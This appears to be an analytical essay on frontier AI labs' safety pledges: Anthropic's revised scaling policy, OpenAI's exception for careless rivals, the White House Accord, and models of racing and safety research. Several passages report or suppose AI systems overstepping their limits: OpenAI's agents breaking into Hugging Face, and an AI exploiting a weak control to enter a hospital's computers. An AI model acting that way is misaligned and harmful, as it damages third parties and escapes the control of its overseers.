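The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

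For the less advanced dangers, Anthropic's plans for itself nearly match its recommendations for all developers. It expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its plans and recommendations differ more for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive and attackers backed by a major state, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, records of all its critical development work, and systematic checks for misaligned behaviour. It could complete all of these substantial projects and still be unable to make that argument.

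Anthropic's main reason was that a single company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In Gan's model, a lone pause may still reduce the risk, so the argument needs more support than Anthropic gives it.

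Anthropic's announcement adds three practical difficulties. First, the company had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its tests often left it unsure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

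Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Its choice to retreat openly counts in its favour, because people would otherwise have gone on trusting a pledge that required little. Now they at least know to stop relying on the old one.

The new version still contains promises to delay, but each depends on competitors:

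| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
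| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless. A lab feels the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, and the public would most want a promise then. Anthropic would answer that pausing alone also does the least good in such a race. If Anthropic is right, a promise limited to the other cases is the best one it could sincerely make.

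Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the conditions applies and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders know even less about how far apart the labs are, so they often can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping its word. A legislator in this position is more like the one in the invented example who can't observe the rivals than the one who can.

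Anthropic did add promises about information. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company when it goes ahead largely because other labs' models are dangerous anyway. Reports like these can help a legislator estimate how carefully Anthropic is likely to behave, though they can't stop a dangerous training run. In the example, being able to make that estimate was worth 29 points, the difference between 73 and 44.

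### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, but he thinks they misread the policy. He also says he never saw a long voluntary pause as a core aim of such policies. He hoped they would improve companies' safeguards and give regulators something to build on.

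His case is strongest if the old pledge was a mistake. In 2023 nobody knew which protections later models would need. If one company pausing by itself would leave the world in more danger, as Anthropic believes, a company that paused just to keep its word would be putting its reputation ahead of the public. It would be better to admit the mistake early, while people could still make other plans, than to break the promise in a crisis.

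In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them. Competition is a poor excuse for dropping the commitment not to go ahead, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it was in a race. The promise was valuable mainly because it applied during a race, since a lab without rivals would have little reason to rush to train a dangerous model.

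How Anthropic's staff described the policy also matters, because people rely on what they are told as well as on the written terms. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls asking Anthropic employees about earlier, vaguer promises not to push the state of the art forward. He says that in almost every conversation they told him the scaling policy was different, an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. If this recollection is accurate, Karnofsky's point about the revision clause is correct but doesn't settle the matter. A company that lets its staff present a revisable policy as a firm promise gets the benefits of such a promise, such as recruits and goodwill, while remaining free to change the policy.

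Some critics had never relied on Anthropic's policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it, and that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. The request is fair, because anyone can claim afterwards to have expected a pledge to fail. Calling the policy empty is also too strong if it led Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards.

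Even if Anthropic did break its word, the old pledge didn't necessarily raise the risk. To show that it did, a critic would have to find someone who acted on it in a dangerous way, such as a legislator who gave up a stricter law. The evidence so far suggests that the pledges led to laws instead of replacing them. Both Anthropic and GovAI say that company policies of this kind helped to shape regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The pledges may still have reassured legislators, who then asked companies to publish their own safety frameworks when they would otherwise have required particular safeguards. That would be a harm, but neither Anthropic's account nor GovAI's gives any evidence of it.

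Some people also relied on the pledge when they took jobs at Anthropic. Some of them may now be helping to build models under a policy they would not have accepted when they joined. Whether this raised the risk depends partly on whether enough of them are ready to leave or object to make the company respond.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic kept revising the policy after February, and not every change weakened it. In April it added a statement that it remained free to pause even where the policy didn't require it. Later that month it gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same three promises about competitors and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But it also weakens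 a check from February, when Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with a few deletions. It says some information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely.

Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model, the kind the competitor promises cover. Under Version 3.4, it considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so if a normal year's improvements were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be worth an 81-fold increase.

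This threshold turned out to be very hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the relevant documents. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November, METR published a broader investigation, from which METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Reasonable people with unusually good access can therefore disagree about whether a condition in the policy holds.

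According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing on 10 November 2026 that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The statements are compatible because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model. But Anthropic withheld some of the forecasts behind the decision, so readers can't check it. The company said it was still working out the implications.

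Before 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to required safeguards and promised not to train or deploy without them. Under the current policy, meeting this threshold obliges it to delay only if one of the competitor conditions also holds. The first condition requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. It probably doesn't hold, since Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The second requires strong safety arguments from every competitor near the threshold, and Anthropic hasn't announced that it has evidence of such arguments.

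Yet 20 days after the filing, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. It seems to have done more than it had promised, which is the reverse of a half-kept commitment. In the short run this may be just as good for safety as keeping a pledge, but others can't plan around a delay that wasn't promised. A rival that would have slowed down if Anthropic did couldn't have been sure that Anthropic would, and a regulator can't assume that Anthropic will do the same next year.

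Amodei calls the recent measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so some of them may still become commitments. He writes in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That statement sounds stronger than anything in the current policy, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him or who else would see the evidence. By the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for safety claims, nobody can yet rely on the statement.

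### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI also makes its safeguards depend partly on competitors. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it manages severe risks, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

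OpenAI promises safeguards by default and allows itself an exception, while Anthropic makes no general promise to delay but lists the cases in which it would accept a delay. OpenAI's approach is easier to rely on in one respect, because people can assume the safeguards are in place until OpenAI announces otherwise. An announcement gives legislators and customers a chance to respond, although a law may take years to pass and a model can be on sale within days.

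The exception makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same instructions prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a lab. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage came from OpenAI's own systems, and it would have been no smaller if another company had been equally careless.

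Staying more protective than a careless rival may not require much. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a similar system at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. Still, if every lab adopted the same exception and stuck to it, nobody could use it, because each would have to wait for another to lower its safeguards first. The exception therefore does harm only if at least one capable developer hasn't made the same promise or breaks it, which seems likely in a worldwide race.

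### How far companies keep voluntary commitments

To estimate how reliable a pledge is, a legislator needs a record of past ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the American government from 2023 onwards, well before the accord of September 2026. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and looked for evidence in what the companies had published. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

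These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, though it might have sensible reasons for keeping the details from thieves. An average of about one half also doesn't mean that a new pledge has an even chance of being kept, because some of the commitments, such as publishing research, were easy to keep. A promise to stop training a profitable model is much harder to keep, and hardly any company has been tested on one.

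Companies have found smaller failures in their own reviews. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its scaling policy, it found that, besides running tests late, it had replaced some test tasks without first updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. It may well be right, since the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, but it was assessing its own conduct. It has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether the results were safe.

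Goals that a lab doesn't promise to meet can also get results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It aimed to do this by January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

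That is one success, and Anthropic chose both the goal and the test. A lab racing its competitors could also pursue this goal without slowing down, since better testing of safeguards doesn't require anyone to stop training models. Outsiders would learn more about whether goals can replace promises from a goal that would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

### Pledges with penalties

Most of these pledges have no penalty for breaking them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied pledges that do in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which many players follow simple strategies and copy the ones that earn more. Players choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, as in the online race experiment that Han later worked on.

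Han and colleagues compared two ways of discouraging risk. The first penalizes every player who develops unsafely, which can backfire when the danger is small because it slows development that would have benefited society. The second lets players choose whether to promise to develop safely, and penalizes only those who break that promise. They found that the second led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they examined, whether other players or an institution imposed the penalty.

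The result supports voluntary commitments that carry a penalty for withdrawal, which AI companies rarely make. Anthropic rewrote its policy through its own board, and the main consequence was criticism. If the players in Han and colleagues' model could withdraw from an agreement without penalty, the agreement wouldn't discourage them from cutting corners. The model also has no legislator who might abandon a law because of a pledge, so it can't capture the harm in the invented example. In that example, a penalty would make the lab more likely to keep its word and give the legislator a better reason to believe it.

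A penalty requires proof that a company broke its promise. Suppose that ignoring a pledge is worth $10 billion to a lab, and there is a 50% chance that anyone can prove it did so. If the lab cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the pledge depends on whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2, the chance of proof is lower and the penalty has to be larger. A promise to admit evaluators by a certain date, or to wait a fixed number of days before using a new model, is much easier to enforce because outsiders can check it against a calendar.

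## Adding safety work without slowing the race

Safety research seems the easiest of the ideal lab's traits for a racing lab to copy. The lab can look for faults in its models and build defences against misuse without waiting for anyone else to act, and finding a fault is useful however fast the lab develops its models.

People who argue that such safety work backfires may mean that a lab with better safeguards takes more risks elsewhere and loses part of the gain (an offset), or that the extra risks outweigh the gain and make a catastrophe more likely than before (a reversal). For example, a driver who gets better brakes and goes a little faster is still safer than before, but one who goes much faster may not be.

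### Safer labs that race faster

In Gan's model of three labs racing through a takeoff, each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. Gan also works out what happens if every lab has to spend more:

| Safety research | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
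| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs speed up here because more safety research makes delay less valuable to them. Once the research has removed much of the danger, an extra month of delay reduces it by less.

By Gan's formulas, raising the safety share to 25% would cut the risk to about 46% if labs kept capability research at 50%. But because they raise capability research to 75% and finish the takeoff about two months sooner, the risk falls only to 53.6%, and they lose roughly a quarter of the reduction.

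The result is similar if safety research becomes more productive on the same budget. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk would drop from 75% to 63% if they kept racing at the same speed. But they would raise capability research to 61%, so the risk would drop only to 66%. For productivity improvements between 25% and 100%, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

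Making safety research less productive doesn't make these labs more careful. If it were a quarter less productive, they would have less reason to wait, because they would learn less by waiting. They would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would rise to 89%. This counts against withholding safety research as a way to slow a race.

In this model, faster racing can't cancel the whole benefit of a 25% improvement. Even if labs moved to the maximum of 95% capability research, the risk would be about 72%. After a 10% improvement, the same move would put the risk at about 78%, which is higher than at the start. An improvement could therefore increase the risk only if it were small and made labs race much faster. Gan's labs react far less strongly than that, since even the 25% improvement moves them only to 61% capability research.

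One lab acting alone also lowers the risk. If it raises its safety share to 25% while its rivals change nothing, the risk falls from 75% to about 68%, given Gan's assumption that each lab produces a third of the hazard. If the lab also puts all its remaining computing power into capability research, the risk still falls to about 69%.

Gan's labs can do this because they ignore the revenue from serving customers. They put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

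### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

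Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies share no government-appointed auditor or testing method, so a clean audit may mean more at one company than at another. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

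An agreement like this doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab gains as much by speeding up as before, but it can still lower the risk. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 10%, the risk would fall from 75% to 67.5%, even after the labs had sped up.

It is unclear whether the audits would achieve this much. Confirming that a company's controls work doesn't make the company do more research, and Gan notes that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. But the audits could do good that the model leaves out, for example by exposing a weak control before an AI exploits it to break into a hospital's computers.

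The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Gan points out that such a law would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab choose its speed. In the model, a safety share of 25% brings the risk down to 54% without a common rule on speed and to 4% with one. Safety work helps either way, but most of the original risk remains without a limit on speed.

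### The doomed climber

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024) argues that safety work can make the outcome worse. In its example, a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher and die in the fall instead of breaking a few bones, and someone who knew this shouldn't give it to her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

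1. A safety failure will occur, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Racing makes the third premise more plausible. Suppose a safeguard postpones the first failure by a year. A lab that moves only as fast as safety allows may have slightly more powerful models by then, while a racing lab may have far more powerful ones. The same safeguard could therefore be more dangerous in a race, and the case against partial imitation depends on this kind of interaction.

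The first premise is harder to defend. If the hazard stayed at 10% a year forever, a failure would eventually happen. But if it started at 10% and halved every year, the yearly hazards would add up to only 20%, and the chance of ever having a failure would be about 18%. Failure is therefore certain only if safety never improves fast enough.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to think that safety won't keep pace with the danger from AI. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and off switches, which limits how reliable it can be. It also requires precision, whereas even a random use of great power can do a lot of damage. Finally, even if AI improved safety and increased the danger equally on average, a temporary imbalance could be enough for a disaster.

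These are good reasons to expect that some hazard will always remain, but a small one could take a very long time to cause a failure. If the chance of failure stays at 0.1% a year, a failure is certain eventually, but the chance of one within a century is less than 10%.

The later harm doesn't have to be certain for the argument to hold, if it is bad enough. Suppose that the climber will certainly break an ankle without chalk, and that dying would be a thousand times worse. Then giving her chalk is a mistake if it leaves her with more than a one in a thousand chance of a fatal fall.

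This calculation assumes that the broken ankle ends the climb. An early AI failure may not stop development. OpenAI, for example, paused training for only two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If development continues after a small disaster, a lab without the safeguard may go on to cause the large one as well.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss this reply through the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be a larger one. They answer that with AI, an early disaster might make a later one less likely, just as the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

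That answer is hard to reconcile with another of theirs. Some people hope that a serious first failure would teach us how to prevent others, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that institutions may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. If people can't learn from disasters in time, letting a small one happen achieves little. The argument works best if people learn a great deal from small disasters and much less from the safety research that would have prevented them.

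They also consider measures that soften the fall, such as a net. They expect these to face the same three difficulties as prevention, and they worry that softening measures could also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles attached to the mountain both help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she falls, so she may fall from higher up and be hurt less. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. Staff who monitor a model and can shut it down will prevent some failures and limit the damage from others.

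Another reply is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative. The reply is also irrelevant to whether safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

The argument also weakens once the climber is high enough. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that a fall can't get worse once it is certain to be fatal, though they doubt that AI has such a limit, because it might do worse things than kill everyone. But there is a limit if we ask only how likely a catastrophe is. Chalk then does harm only if it takes the climber from a survivable height to a fatal one. If a failure would already be catastrophic, postponing it gives people more time to prevent it.

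### When a safety rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how weak safety rules can reduce safety even when no one is racing. One company makes a general AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

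Suppose revenue equals the product's final level of safety, the companies split it evenly, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The maker can now add nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist receives 0.245 in revenue and has costs of 0.2401, so it makes barely enough profit to stay in business. The maker also receives 0.245 but has no costs. Its profit has risen, while the product's safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

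With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, a drop of up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the maker earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will lower safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and have costs of this general form.

Raising the minimum to 0.5 or more removes the problem, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one. Requiring the maker to reach 0.25 as well also works. The maker can then no longer leave everything to the specialist, and the product's safety returns to 0.5.

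Stronger rules for both companies can even raise their profits. If the maker has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They wouldn't do this without a rule, because each would gain by cutting back while the other kept investing.

The White House Accord avoids the mistake of regulating only specialists, because its signatories include the makers of the general models. But the economic model assumes strict penalties for breaking the rules, and the accord has none. The economic model also assumes that customers pay for all the safety they get, but they are unlikely to pay in full for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

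A racing lab could still cause a similar reversal on its own. It could admit outside evaluators and then cut its own testing team because the evaluators were there. If the evaluators found fewer faults than the team would have, the lab would be less safe, even though the evaluators were useful in themselves.

### Research that removes a reason to wait

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 forum post, argues that even successful safety research can raise the risk. Company leaders and policymakers probably won't allow a system to be deployed until the problems that are obvious to them are solved, but leaders may deploy a system with problems that are hard to see or understand. Solving an obvious problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to find the hidden ones. This might benefit a reckless lab most, if only the obvious problems would have stopped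 it from deploying.

Suppose a hidden problem has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a lab deploys its system in one year, and a 20% chance if it deploys in two. Researchers will solve a different, obvious problem in two years, or in one year with extra help. If the lab waits to deploy until the obvious problem is solved, the extra help brings deployment forward by a year and raises the risk from the hidden problem to 30%, up from 20%.

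If the lab will deploy in one year whatever happens, the extra research can only do good. Suppose the obvious problem, if still unsolved by then, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The total risk is then 44% without the research and 30% with it. With these numbers, the research does harm on average only if the lab is more than about 58% likely to wait.

The best reply to the forum argument is that competition may lead companies to deploy systems they know are dangerous. The more firmly a lab is committed to racing, the less likely an unsolved safety problem is to delay its releases, and the more likely solving the problem is to make its systems safer without speeding up their release. A lab can't consistently claim both that it has to release models on its rivals' schedule and that safety research would speed it up by removing its reasons to wait.

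But labs sometimes hold a model back until safety work is done, and doing that work then speeds up the release. Fixing the problems that led OpenAI to halt GPT-6.1 Astra would probably bring its release forward. Under Anthropic's earlier promise not to launch certain models without stricter safeguards, finishing the safeguards likewise allowed a launch. That doesn't make the promise a mistake, since without it Anthropic might have launched with weaker safeguards.

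Safety research, like a pause by one lab, might also let reckless labs take the lead if new safeguards take time and only careful labs adopt them. Safeguards that take too little time to affect the race don't pose this problem, and a law could require all labs to adopt the slower ones.

### What turns an offset into a reversal

Safety work raises the overall risk only if it leads to a decision that does more harm than the work does good. A lab might deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back, or a company might stop making an investment that did more good than the new safeguard. In the climber argument, the safety work would have to prevent or delay an early disaster that would have led people to prevent a worse one. Racing makes the unwise deployment less likely to result from safety work, because a racing lab is less inclined to hold a system back in the first place. But racing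 strengthens the climber argument, because AI becomes more powerful while the first failure is delayed.

Some safety research also speeds up development directly. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks's warning that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both prevent accidents and make the model a better research assistant. Whether such a method does harm depends on how much it speeds labs up. Judging by Gan's figures, a modest acceleration would cancel only part of a substantial safety gain.

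The effect of adding safety work also depends on where a lab gets the resources for it. In Gan's table, labs take the extra computing power from their customers and then speed up. If they took it from capability research instead, cutting that from 50% to 30% to raise safety research from 5% to 25%, the takeoff would last about three months longer. The risk would fall to about 36%, compared with 54% when labs take the computing power from customers and speed up. Anthropic's transfer of engineers from capability work to safety in late 2026 is closer to the second case, provided it doesn't hire replacements.
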